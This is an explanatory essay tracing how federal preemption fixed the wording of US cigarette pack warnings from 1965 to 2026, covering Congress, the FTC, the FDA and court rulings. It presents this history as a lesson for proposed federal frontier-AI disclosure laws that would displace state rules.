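# US cigarette warning labels under federal preemption, 1984 to 2026, and the lesson for a federal frontier AI disclosure standard

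## How a federal warning label can block every other warning

A cigarette pack sold in the United States in late 2026 carries one of four health warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. One reads, in full, "SURGEON GENERAL'S WARNING: Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide." The other three name lung cancer, heart disease, emphysema and harm to a pregnancy, and advise that quitting reduces the risks. None of the four mentions addiction, stroke or the danger of secondhand smoke. The U.S. Congress's *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) set their exact wording and required manufacturers to rotate them every quarter. It also kept them on the side of the pack, where the previous label had been, and mostly at the same letter size. ACS CAN's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), a court filing by health groups led by the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, describes the warnings as "unnoticed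 and stale". The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2020), also concluded that they are effectively "invisible".

Congress has tried to replace the old warnings. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 (the Tobacco Control Act) listed nine new ones and told the FDA to pair them with color pictures of what smoking does to the body. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, former FDA commissioner Califf (2026) counts 140 countries that already require such graphic warnings, but no American pack has had to carry one. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, is misleading on this point because it prints the nine 2009 warnings and mentions only in a later note that they take effect 15 months after the FDA issues its picture rule. Until then, the old warnings "remain in force", Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company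 versus Food & Drug Administration*. Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), a law-firm commentary on that ruling, says only that they are "likely" still in effect.

Bills from 2025 and 2026 would require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and would displace state laws on the same subject. Cigarette labels are an older example of this arrangement, in which federal law requires one disclosure and bars any other. The text of those labels has stayed in place for years after the government itself found that it no longer works.

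### The label from 1965 to 2026

Cigarette warnings are governed by the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act (the Labeling Act), which Congress passed in 1965. It required one mild caution on every pack and barred anyone from requiring a further health statement there. A 1969 amendment strengthened the caution and widened the limits on what states could do about cigarette advertising. Congress adopted four rotating warnings in 1984 and, in 2009, nine more that were meant to replace them. The FDA issued its first rule requiring picture warnings in 2011, but a federal appeals court in Washington threw it out the next year. The agency issued a second rule in March 2020 with eleven warnings, only two of them from Congress's list. Tobacco companies sued within weeks, and in August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, left that rule suspended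 while the case continues.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which binds the judges of every state to federal law. *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) explains that courts presume Congress meant to leave the states' traditional powers alone unless it clearly intended otherwise. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. Courts can also infer it, for instance when a company could not obey both the federal and the state rule, when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law, or when a state law would obstruct Congress's goals. The cigarette label involves express preemption, so most of the argument over it concerns the meaning of particular words in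 the statute.

A federal standard can set a floor for state law, a ceiling, or both. A floor is a minimum, and states can require more unless there is also a ceiling, which forbids it. The federal minimum wage is only a floor, and many states set a higher wage. Cigarette packs have both a floor and a ceiling, because manufacturers must print the federal warning and states may not require any other statement about health on the pack.

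This ceiling comes from the U.S. Code's *Preemption* section, under which "no statement relating to smoking and health" beyond the federal one "shall be required on any cigarette package". Because the clause names no particular bodies, it binds all of them, including city councils and state legislatures. It also bound every federal agency without exception until 2009, when Congress exempted statements that the FDA requires under the Tobacco Control Act. The clause bars only requirements, so a manufacturer may still choose to print a stronger warning. But it bars a required statement even when that statement is consistent with the federal one. For example, a state could not require packs to carry the sentence "Cigarettes are addictive", even though it is true, compatible with the federal warning, and was approved by Congress itself in 2009.

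The declared purposes of the 1965 act, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" labeling rules. The second purpose has some force as a reason for a federal ceiling. A company that ships the same pack to fifty states would face real costs if each state wrote its own label, and smokers might learn little from a pack crowded with competing statements. But if the federal warning is weak, a ceiling leaves it as the only warning anyone can require, whereas under a floor any state could require a stronger one for its own residents.

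Congress can narrow preemption with a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws that remain in force. In 2009, it added one for advertising to the Labeling Act. States may now restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, "but not content". They still cannot regulate the words on the pack.

### State orders and damages suits

State law can push a company to warn people in two ways, and a preemption clause may block one but not the other. If a state legislature ordered cigarette makers to print that smoking causes bladder cancer before they could sell any packs, the Labeling Act would preempt the order. Suppose instead that a smoker with bladder cancer sues the maker for failing to warn her, relying on the state's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. If she wins, the court makes the company pay her money. It doesn't order the company to print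 anything, but a company that expects many more such verdicts has a strong reason to print the warning anyway.

The justices of the Supreme Court split in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) over whether the second route, lawsuits for damages, counts as a "requirement". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court found "no general, inherent conflict" between such lawsuits and a federal bar on state-ordered warnings, and it read the clause about packages as aimed at legislatures and agencies. The clause about advertising had broader wording after 1969, and a plurality reasoned that paying compensation can be "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". It therefore held that smokers could not sue over warnings missing from advertisements, though they could still sue over outright lies. Justice Antonin Scalia would have barred every claim, because he thought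 the test should be whether a verdict practically compels what the state may not order directly. Three other justices would have let all of the claims proceed.

If a federal disclosure standard blocks state orders but allows damages suits, a company can still be made to pay for failing to warn of a hazard, and the damages can grow as more is learned about the hazard. If Congress blocks both, the company meets its entire legal duty to warn by printing the federal text.

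### Who can change a warning

Congress can change a warning by passing another statute, limited only by the Constitution and the ordinary difficulty of getting a bill through both chambers.

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. According to the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health, under the 1984 law the Justice Department enforced the warning requirement and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, approved each company's plan for rotating the labels. Neither had power over the wording. The Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA limited power over the text. The agency may "adjust" the format, type size, pictures and text of the labels if it finds that the change would improve public understanding of the risks. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the FDA on how much change the word "adjust" allows.

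Courts can strike down (vacate) a warning rule, postpone it during a lawsuit, or order a late agency to act, but they don't write the warnings. After a court struck down the first picture rule, the FDA said in 2013 that it would write another. It had not done so by 2016, when a group of health organizations sued. According to ACS CAN, one of the plaintiffs, Judge Indira Talwani of the federal district court in Massachusetts found in 2018 that the agency had "unlawfully withheld" and "unreasonably delayed" the warnings. In 2019 she set deadlines for a proposed and a final rule but left the contents to the FDA. The 2020 rule exists largely because of that order.

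These limits favor the existing warning. When a court blocks a new warning, the old one stays on the pack, and the judge does not write a better replacement. The 2009 statute strengthened this effect by tying its nine new warning sentences to the picture rule, so an objection to the pictures, or to the FDA's choice of texts, also holds back the nine sentences.

### Compelled disclosure

A warning label is also a compelled disclosure, speech that the government orders a company to make. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, so a company can challenge a label even if Congress clearly authorized it. Retailers who joined a suit in Georgia against the 2020 rule objected that it would force them to "speak against their own products", in the words of Tobacco Reporter's *Georgia Judge Vacates FDA Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*.

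Courts have not accepted the objection in that broad form, which would invalidate most consumer labels, from allergens to fuel economy. They apply a lenient test, named after the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, to disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. Under that test, the government has to show little more than that the disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. For other disclosures, it must show evidence that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest. The choice of test can decide a case. The court that struck down the 2011 rule required proof that pictures would reduce smoking and found the evidence insufficient. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit applied the lenient test to the 2020 rule and found the new warnings "factual and uncontroversial", as ACHI's *2 Supreme Court Actions Have Implications for FDA's Ability to Regulate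 Tobacco* reports.

A state that wanted to require its own cigarette warning would face two separate obstacles, preemption and the First Amendment. Preemption determines which government may order a warning, while the First Amendment limits what any government may order. The FDA is now exempt from the federal labeling law's bar on other warnings when it acts within its powers, but the warnings it orders must still satisfy the First Amendment.

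### Three possible causes of an unchanged label

It is tempting to blame preemption for the whole record, but at least three things could have kept the 1984 text on the pack.

The first possible cause is that Congress fixed the wording in a statute. A regulator with power over the text could have revised it as the medical evidence grew, but only Congress can change a statute. If this is the main cause, the history should include proposals for new warnings that stalled in Congress, and an agency that wanted to act but lacked the power.

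The preemption clause stopped states from requiring newer warnings beside the federal one, which the fixed federal text alone would not have done. This mattered only if states would otherwise have required such warnings. There is some reason to think California would have, because a 1986 state law on toxic substances led to an agreement that put warnings about cancer and reproductive harm on tobacco packages that federal label requirements did not cover. But one state's conduct is weak evidence about the other 49.

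Court rulings against the replacement warnings are the most visible cause, but also the most limited in time. They cannot explain the first 27 years, because the FDA did not issue a new warning until 2011. They clearly matter for the years since, though they overlap with the other causes. A Texas district court postponed the 2020 rule in January 2025, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA required eleven, so that ruling was partly a result of fixed wording.

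Congress could still revise the label after 1965, when federal law fixed its wording and barred other warnings. It did so twice by 1984, but no rewrite has appeared on cigarette packs in the forty-two years since.

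## 1964 to 1984: the first warnings and the bar on any others

On January 11, 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General published *Smoking and Health*. *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health* (Klebe, 1979) reports that when the Surgeon General chose the committee's ten members, federal agencies, health organizations and the tobacco industry could each veto any candidate without giving a reason, and anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking was ineligible. The committee still found that smoking causes lung cancer in men and is the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States, and it linked smoking to a 70 percent increase in men's death rates at a given age. It said the hazard called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not specify what action.

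### The FTC's 1964 rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted first, announcing a week after the report came out that it planned to require a health warning on cigarette packs and in advertisements. According to *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking* (Friedman, 2025), the wording it proposed in January linked smoking to cancer and to the overall death rate. The references to death worried cigarette companies, which lobbied against them. In June the FTC issued a final rule that let each manufacturer write its own warning, as long as the warning clearly said that smoking can lead to death from cancer and other illnesses.

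The FTC relied on its general power to stop deceptive practices, since Congress had passed no law on cigarette warnings. *Trade Regulation* (Ravech, 1964), a law review note from that autumn, explains the FTC's view that an advertisement showing the pleasures of smoking but not the dangers gave the false impression that smoking was harmless, so the advertiser had to disclose the dangers too. The FTC usually brought a case against one company at a time. It had adopted a method for writing "trade regulation rules", which bind a whole industry at once, only in 1963. Its first such rules covered sleeping bags, dry cell batteries and binoculars.

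An industry representative told the FTC that the whole proceeding was outside its legal powers. Ravech also had doubts, because some of the precedents the FTC cited involved goods that buyers could mistake for a better grade of the same product, whereas a person who buys cigarettes gets exactly what the label describes. Ravech also thought it unfair to settle disputed facts in a rulemaking, where companies lacked the protections of a trial, but still expected the courts to uphold the rule because they usually deferred to agencies on procedure.

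Congress acted before the rule took effect, so no court ever ruled on it. The FTC's warning might have failed in court anyway, though a critic of the rule thought it would survive.

### How Congress replaced the rule

The House commerce committee opened hearings on smoking the day the FTC issued its rule. In August 1964 it asked the FTC for a six-month delay so that Congress could study the subject. The FTC agreed within days and moved the starting date from January 1 to July 1, 1965.

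The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman that getting Congress to preempt the agencies became the tobacco industry's "overall strategy", because lawmakers were friendlier to the industry than regulators were.

Some bills in 1965 did not favor the companies. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon proposed giving the FTC explicit authority over cigarette labels and advertising, and her proposal included a warning that would list how much of each harmful substance a cigarette yields. Representative Morris Udall wanted to bring smoking products under the federal food and drug law, a step Congress did not take until 2009. The Senate Commerce Committee instead approved a bill from its chairman, Warren Magnuson, that put a single warning on packs and prohibited every other authority from requiring a different one. Magnuson's original bill also required tar and nicotine figures on packs, but the committee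 removed that requirement.

The Senate passed the bill 72 to 5. It differed from the House mainly over advertising. The Senate wanted a three-year bar on requiring warnings in advertisements, while the House wanted a permanent one. Negotiators settled on a bar that would expire on July 1, 1969, and the House approved the compromise 286 to 103. Several members of Congress then urged President Lyndon Johnson to veto the bill, writing that it "protects only the cigarette industry", but he signed it on July 27, 1965.

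Congress passed the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (Labeling Act) in 1965. The warning it required began with the word "Caution", as did the sample warning that the FTC had offered a year earlier, which is reproduced in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an online archive.

| | FTC rule, June 1964 | Labeling Act, July 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Text after "Caution" | Smoking is "Dangerous to Health" and "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases" (a sample) | "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" (mandatory) |
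| Who chose the words | Each manufacturer, within limits | Congress |
| Where the warning had to appear | Packs and advertising | Packs only |
| Who could change the requirement | The FTC, with a new rule | Congress, with a new statute |

In its sample warning, the FTC stated as fact that smoking is dangerous and hedged only on whether it would kill a particular smoker. Congress removed the references to cancer and death and made the danger itself uncertain. The law required companies to say only that smoking "may be hazardous", eighteen months after the government's own committee had found that it causes lung cancer in men.

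Congress required a warning on every pack from January 1, 1966, and avoided the lawsuit that the FTC's rule would probably have faced. The companies saw some benefit in the label, because smokers who later became ill would find it harder to argue that nobody had warned them.

### The 1965 preemption section, clause by clause

Section 5 of the Labeling Act has four subsections, and together they show that Congress meant to restrain federal agencies as well as states.

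Subsection (a) bars every government body from requiring any other health statement on the pack. It had no expiry date.

Subsection (b) applied the same rule to advertising, so no one could require a health statement in a company's advertisements if its packs carried the federal warning. A company could therefore avoid warnings in its advertisements, where it presented smoking as attractive, by printing one mild sentence on the pack.

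Subsection (c), which names the FTC, left the agency's power over deceptive cigarette advertising intact "Except as is otherwise provided in subsections (a) and (b)". The exception makes sense only if those two subsections bind the FTC. The agency could still take action against a company that lied in an advertisement, but it could not order the company to add a warning. Congress neither affirmed nor denied in subsection (c) that the FTC had the authority to issue its 1964 rule, the legal question Ravech had raised.

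Subsection (d) required the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to report to Congress every year on the health effects of smoking, and the FTC to report every year on cigarette advertising and how well the label worked. Both agencies could recommend new legislation, but only Congress could replace the warning.

The Supreme Court later read the section the same way, describing the 1965 text in *Cipollone* as a limit on both "state and federal rulemaking bodies" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

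The expiry date, set separately in section 10, covers only the provisions "which affect the regulation of advertising". Subsection (b) was therefore due to expire in July 1969, three and a half years after the law took effect, while subsection (a) would continue until Congress repealed it. Popular accounts sometimes mistakenly treat the whole bar as temporary. The Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*, for example, says that the law blocked stricter rules for four years. Section 10 also preserved whatever authority federal agencies had before 1965. If Congress did nothing by the deadline, the FTC could return to the advertising warnings it had ordered in 1964.

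### Pressure before the deadline

Members of Congress who thought the 1965 warning was too weak tried to replace it well before 1969. Klebe lists 1967 bills by Magnuson, Representative John Moss and Senator Robert Kennedy. Moss and Kennedy wanted a stronger warning, and all three wanted companies to disclose tar and nicotine. Magnuson held three days of hearings, but none of the bills advanced in 1967 or 1968.

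The most important change of those years came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations and which the Labeling Act did not mention. In January 1967, a lawyer named John Banzhaf complained to the FCC that stations broadcast cigarette commercials without telling their audiences about the risks. The FCC agreed that smoking was a controversial public issue and that its "fairness doctrine" therefore applied. The doctrine required stations that presented one side of such an issue to present the other, so those that ran cigarette commercials now had to give "a significant amount of time" to messages against smoking. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968.

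The preemption clause was worded narrowly enough that the FCC's order did not contradict it. Subsection (b) prohibited requiring a statement inside a cigarette advertisement, but the FCC required broadcasters to air separate messages. A smoker watching television in 1968 might see a blunt message about cancer, even though the label on her cigarettes still read only that smoking "may be hazardous".

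In February 1969, five months before the 1965 restrictions on advertising rules were due to end, the FCC proposed banning cigarette commercials from radio and television. In May the FTC again proposed requiring a health warning in cigarette advertising. Both agencies were preparing for the restrictions to end.

### The law of 1969

The House passed a bill in June 1969, but the Senate did not vote until December, and the two chambers agreed on a final text only in March 1970. President Richard Nixon signed it on April 1, nine months after the advertising provisions had expired. The resulting law, the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970), made four main changes.

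First, it strengthened the warning on the pack, which from November 1970 read, "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health." The new wording replaced "may be hazardous" with "is dangerous" and cited a medical authority, but still named no disease. A version in the Senate's records, displayed by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, added "and May Cause Lung Cancer or Other Diseases", but the final law omitted those words.

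The act also banned cigarette commercials on radio and television after January 1, 1971. The ban removed the industry's most prominent advertising, but it also ended stations' obligation to air free messages against smoking. The FCC had imposed that obligation because the stations carried cigarette commercials.

Third, Congress rewrote the advertising clause, and nearly every change in its wording affected the states.

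| | 1965 clause on advertising | 1969 clause on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | A required "statement" about smoking and health | Any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" |
| Whom it binds | Every government body | States, including their cities and counties |
| What it covers | Advertising | Advertising and promotion |
| When it ends | July 1, 1969 | No end date |

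The old clause barred states from requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements, but not from restricting the advertisements themselves, for instance by keeping billboards away from schools. The new clause also barred restrictions that states adopted for health reasons. Courts later disagreed about whether the broader wording also stopped injured smokers from suing.

The new clause no longer bound the FTC, but the act prohibited the agency from taking any action on its pending advertising rule before July 1971. After that, the FTC would have to send Congress the full text of any such rule and wait six months, so that Congress could "act if it so desires".

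Congress copied the pack clause, subsection (a), into the new law word for word, again without an expiry date, so neither a state nor the FTC could add anything to the new warning on the pack.

### What the expiry date achieved

The deadline seems to have been the main reason Congress took up cigarette warnings again in 1969. Bills to strengthen the warning had failed in the two previous years, but by 1969 doing nothing would have left the companies worse off, because the FTC and fifty state legislatures would have been free to require warnings in advertisements. Lawmakers who wanted to protect the companies needed a new statute, and those who wanted a stronger warning could demand one in exchange. The bargain also strengthened the pack warning, even though the clause barring other warnings on packs had not expired.

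This is a single case, and other pressures were at work. The annual health reports had strengthened the findings of 1964, and the FCC's proposal would have threatened broadcast advertising with or without a deadline. But the years after 1970 are a useful comparison, because Congress set no new expiry date and the warning on the pack then stayed the same for about fifteen years.

Most of the benefits went to the federal government. The FTC recovered its power over advertising, and in August 1970 it proposed a rule requiring companies to disclose tar and nicotine levels in their advertisements. It suspended the proposal when they agreed to do so voluntarily. In 1972 it reached a settlement with the six major manufacturers that put the pack warning in their advertisements too. Both times, the companies were dealing with an agency that could act against them over their advertising. The FTC had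 no comparable power over the pack, so it could not bargain for a better warning there.

When the 1965 clause expired, states were briefly free to require health statements in cigarette advertising. Congress closed that gap by making the new clause effective from July 1, 1969, nine months before the president signed it, so a state requirement passed in those months would have been preempted retroactively. The new clause also restricted states more broadly than the old one and had no end date.

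The companies gave up broadcast advertising and accepted a firmer warning. In return, they got lasting protection from state advertising rules and an end to the antismoking messages that broadcasters had been running alongside cigarette commercials.

There is also reason to doubt that the FTC would have informed smokers better if Congress had left it alone. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee 1985), written by an FTC economist in a personal capacity, argues that the agency had itself suppressed useful information. In the early 1950s companies competed by suggesting that rival brands were more harmful, which frightened smokers and reduced sales for the whole industry. The FTC's 1955 advertising guidelines ended nearly all such claims. From 1957 to 1960 the agency tolerated advertisements that gave tar and nicotine levels, and the average level in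 the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third. In 1960 it arranged an industry agreement that stopped those advertisements too.

Calfee's evidence concerns claims that companies chose to make, not warnings that a government requires. The Congressional Research Service also notes that smokers of low-tar brands often change how they smoke and take in as much as before, so the measured fall in tar may overstate the benefit to smokers. Still, the history he describes is a fair objection to simply contrasting a capable agency with a timid Congress. An agency can also suppress health information, though it can reverse its own policy without a new statute, as the FTC did on tar and nicotine in the late 1960s.

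### Other federal agencies in the 1970s

In the 1970s Congress also excluded tobacco from laws that other regulators enforced. *Legislation*, a list of federal tobacco laws from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, shows that the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 left tobacco out of its definition of a controlled substance, and that Congress excluded tobacco from the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976.

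One of these exclusions followed an attempt to regulate cigarettes under the existing law on hazardous substances. In 1973 Senator Frank Moss and the American Public Health Association asked the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to set a maximum tar level and ban cigarettes above it. The commission decided in 1974 that it lacked the authority. Congress settled the question in 1976 by amending the law to exclude tobacco.

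The Labeling Act already kept these agencies from changing the words on the pack, but the exclusions also limited what else they could do about cigarettes. By the end of the decade the FTC was the main federal agency still studying the warnings, and it had power only over advertising.

### The FTC staff study of 1981

The FTC had sent Congress a smoking report in most years since 1967, and most of those reports had asked for a different warning. In May 1981 its staff went further and presented evidence about what smokers knew. The staff concluded that the warning had become so "worn out" that fewer than 3 percent of adults exposed to it read it, according to *Cancer warning 'worn out'* (1981), a United Press International story in The Michigan Daily.

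Most of the study's estimates of public knowledge came from two surveys that the FTC had commissioned. Gallup questioned 1,500 people in 1978, and Roper conducted 2,000 interviews in 1980. The results showed that most people knew smoking was risky but that many did not know what the risks were:

- About 20 percent did not know that smoking causes cancer, and more than 40 percent did not know that it causes 80 percent of lung cancer.
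- Thirty percent, or some 50 million people, were unaware of any link with heart disease.
- About 60 percent did not know that smoking causes most cases of emphysema.
- Nearly half of women did not know that smoking during pregnancy raises the risk of stillbirth and miscarriage.
- Thirty percent of the public, and 41 percent of smokers, did not know that smoking shortens a typical 30-year-old man's life at all.

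The last result is the most striking, because smokers handled the warning every day and still knew less than the public as a whole. Some may have preferred not to believe the warning. But it also told them little, since it said smoking was dangerous without saying how.

Because these surveys measured knowledge at one point in time, they could not show how much people would have known if the pack had carried a different warning. A more specific warning might also have lost its effect after a decade. The surveys do support the narrower conclusion that after ten years of the 1969 text, and fifteen years of some warning on every pack, large parts of the public still did not know basic facts that the government had established long before.

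Accounts differ on whether the staff made a recommendation. The wire story says that the study made no specific recommendations and offered options for public comment, including a rotating series of short warnings in advertisements, such as "Lung Cancer: The Major Cause is Smoking". Rosemary Rosso, an FTC attorney whose talk appears in the Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health's *Meeting Summary* (2000), remembered the staff recommending that shorter, more specific warnings replace the existing text in rotation. The wire story is probably the better guide to the proposal's formal status because it dates from the day after the release. In both accounts, the staff had shorter, rotating warnings in mind.

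The study gave the FTC evidence that the warnings on packs and in advertisements were both failing. James Sneed, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said that only Congress could change the words on the pack, but he believed the FTC could require different warnings in advertisements if it found the existing ones deceptive.

### The Act of 1984

Congress responded three years later with the Comprehensive Smoking Education Act. Its stated purpose, recorded in a note in the U.S. Code's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising*, was to provide a "new strategy" for making Americans more aware of the effects of smoking and for spreading research findings in a timely way. Congress also changed one of the Labeling Act's declared aims, from telling people that smoking "may be hazardous" to informing them about "any adverse health effects". It kept the other aim, protecting commerce from inconsistent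 rules.

The *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), as amended, sets out four warnings for packs and slightly shorter versions for billboards. Each begins with "SURGEON GENERAL'S WARNING".

| On packs and in print advertisements | On billboards |
|---|---|
| Smoking Causes Lung Cancer, Heart Disease, Emphysema, And May Complicate Pregnancy. | Smoking Causes Lung Cancer, Heart Disease, And Emphysema. |
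| Quitting Smoking Now Greatly Reduces Serious Risks to Your Health. | Quitting Smoking Now Greatly Reduces Serious Health Risks. |
| Smoking by Pregnant Women May Result in Fetal Injury, Premature Birth, And Low Birth Weight. | Pregnant Women Who Smoke Risk Fetal Injury, And Premature Birth. |
| Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide. | Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide. |

These warnings were an improvement. They were the first on the pack to name diseases and to state that smoking "causes" them. They also covered several of the knowledge gaps in the 1981 surveys, including heart disease, emphysema and the risks of smoking during pregnancy.

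The match is incomplete, though. The FTC staff had suggested short warnings about one disease each, but Congress put three diseases and pregnancy into a single sentence. One of the four rotating warnings names carbon monoxide without explaining why it matters. None of the four says that smoking kills, although the surveys had found that many smokers did not know it shortens life. The FTC had wanted the word "death" on packs in 1964, but none of the three statutes passed over the next twenty years put it there.

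Congress also set the design of the warnings in the statute. In print advertisements, the box around the warning grew by 50 percent, with larger type and a border twice as wide. On packs, the new warnings went into the same small space as the old label, although their opening phrase now appeared in capitals. The FTC staff had found that almost nobody read the old label.

Rotation was meant to keep smokers from getting so used to the warnings that they stopped noticing them. The warning changed every quarter, so someone who smoked a single brand would see all four within a year. Manufacturers also had to have all four in circulation at any one time, so different brands carried different warnings. Small manufacturers could ask to print the four in equal numbers over a year instead. Rotation added some variety, but the same four warnings return every year indefinitely, and they can become as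 familiar as a single one.

The FTC had to approve any rotation plan that met the statutory schedule, so it could not use its review to influence the content of the warnings. The health department also could not update a warning when the medical evidence changed.

Congress may even have reduced the FTC's power over advertising. Until 1984 the warnings in advertisements rested on the 1972 settlement, and Sneed thought the FTC could require different ones. The new act set the advertising warnings by statute, so if the FTC wanted better ones, it now had to contend with wording Congress had chosen. The act preserved the agency's general authority over deceptive cigarette advertising but made an exception for the section containing the warnings.

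The act also required manufacturers to give the health department a yearly list of the ingredients they added to tobacco. Manufacturers did not have to identify which company or brand used each ingredient, and the department had to keep the list confidential, in a locked cabinet or file. The department could report to Congress on any ingredient it considered a health risk, but it could not put a warning about it on the pack.

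Congress also changed what it asked the FTC to report. The 1965 and 1969 laws had told the agency to assess "the effectiveness of cigarette labeling" every year, and such reports had led up to the 1981 study. The amended act still required the FTC to describe the industry's advertising and allowed it to recommend legislation, but no longer required anyone to tell Congress whether the four new warnings worked.

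## 1984 to 2009: why Congress and federal agencies did not revise the text

The 1984 act had no expiry date, so unless Congress acted, the four warnings would stay on the pack indefinitely and any others would remain barred. Federal law did require officials to keep reporting on smoking, and it invited them to recommend new legislation.

### The reports to Congress

The health department and the FTC had owed Congress yearly reports since the 1960s, and these continued until 2000. The U.S. Code's *Reports to Congress by the Secretary and Federal Trade Commission* required each report to include "such recommendations for legislation as he may deem appropriate". The 1984 act added a third report, under a section still printed in the U.S. Code, in which the health secretary must assess every two years federal efforts to inform the public about smoking and "the extent of public knowledge" of its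 effects. The section doesn't mention labels, but a thorough assessment could have shown that the label was failing.

None of these provisions required Congress to hold a hearing, vote or reply, so the warnings stayed in force even if a report found them out of date.

Before 1984 the reports had some influence. According to the Surgeon General's *Warning Label Fact Sheet*, the FTC recommended a warning in 1967 that smoking is dangerous and "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". Two years later Congress adopted the word "dangerous" but left out the rest. The FTC's 1981 study led to the 1984 act.

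In the late 1990s the FTC still quoted its duty to recommend legislation at the start of each report, but the reports it published in 1996, 1997 and 1998 recommended none (Federal Trade Commission, 1996, 1997, 1998). These reports consisted mostly of sales and advertising figures, such as the $5.1 billion that the major companies spent on advertising and promotion in 1996, and did not show whether smokers read the warnings.

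The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was more worried about tar and nicotine ratings. These came from a machine test it had approved in 1967, which did not account for how people change their smoking with low-tar brands. The FTC's *Report to Congress for 1997* (1999) acknowledged that the ratings might mislead people and that the agency lacked the scientific expertise to design a better test. It asked Congress to consider giving the job to a federal health agency. The FTC repeated the request in its *Report to Congress for 1998* (2000) and in testimony in 2003 and later. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in 2009, ten years after the first request.

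By then the yearly reports were no longer mandatory. In 1995 Congress had passed a law to reduce the number of reports it required from agencies. According to the U.S. Code, that law ended both yearly duties on May 15, 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (2001) then asked the public whether it should keep publishing its cigarette reports. The warnings were still required, with no end date, although the duty to recommend changes to them had ended.

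Three months after the duty ended, the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services published *Reducing Tobacco Use* (2000), a Surgeon General's report on how to cut smoking. Its recommendations, as listed in CancerNetwork's *Report urges more anti tobacco programs*, included improved warning labels. Congress did not pass a law on cigarette warnings for another nine years.

### What the FTC did about cigars

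The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had more freedom with cigars because the Labeling Act did not cover them. In 1999 it asked Congress to require health warnings on them. According to CancerNetwork's *FTC wants health warning labels cigars and ad ban*, the agency already had the authority to require the warnings but wanted to give Congress the chance to act first. In June 2000 the FTC announced a settlement with the seven largest cigar companies. It had accused them of deceiving customers by failing to disclose the risks, much the same theory it had used for its 1964 cigarette rule.

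One of the five cigar warnings reads, "Tobacco Smoke Increases The Risk Of Lung Cancer And Heart Disease, Even In Nonsmokers." Cigarettes, which sold in far greater numbers, carried no such warning. The FTC's role with cigarettes was to make sure that companies printed the 1984 text. Around the same time, for instance, it was working with customs officials to get those four warnings onto bidis, thin leaf-rolled cigarettes from India.

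California had required a warning on cigars sold in the state even earlier, through a 1988 settlement under its toxic substances law (California Attorney General, 2000). The president of the cigar makers' association said at the time that it would be "impossible for them to label only for California" (Los Angeles Times, *Warnings to Come Soon on Cigars, Pipe Tobacco*), so smokers in other states would see the warning too.

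With no federal ceiling on cigar warnings, both a state and a federal agency obtained new ones without an act of Congress. The comparison with cigarettes is imperfect because the cigar industry was much smaller, had less influence in Washington, and agreed to the warnings without a long court fight. But the cigar case does show that the FTC was willing to update a tobacco warning when it had the power.

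### What the government learned after 1984

The health department's yearly reports, usually published as reports of the Surgeon General, kept adding to the list of harms. The table compares their main findings with the closest wording in the pack warnings.

| Year | Finding | Nearest words in the 1984 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Secondhand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers | None, apart from harm to a fetus when a pregnant woman smokes |
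| 1988 | Cigarettes are addictive, and nicotine is the drug that makes them so | None |
| 1989 | Smoking is a major cause of stroke | "Heart Disease" |
| 1990 | Smoking causes bladder cancer | "Lung Cancer" |
| 2004 | Smoking causes cancers of the stomach, pancreas, kidney and cervix, acute myeloid leukemia, and cataracts | "Lung Cancer" |
| 2006 | No level of exposure to secondhand smoke is free of risk | None |

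None of these findings reached the cigarette pack, despite the 1984 act's stated aim of spreading research promptly.

The most serious omission from the warnings is addiction. A warning about disease helps someone who can decide each day whether to smoke, but a teenager who plans to quit in a few years also needs to know that quitting may be very hard. The evidence of addiction was strong by 1988, when the Surgeon General's report drew on more than 2,000 scientific articles and the work of more than 50 scientists.

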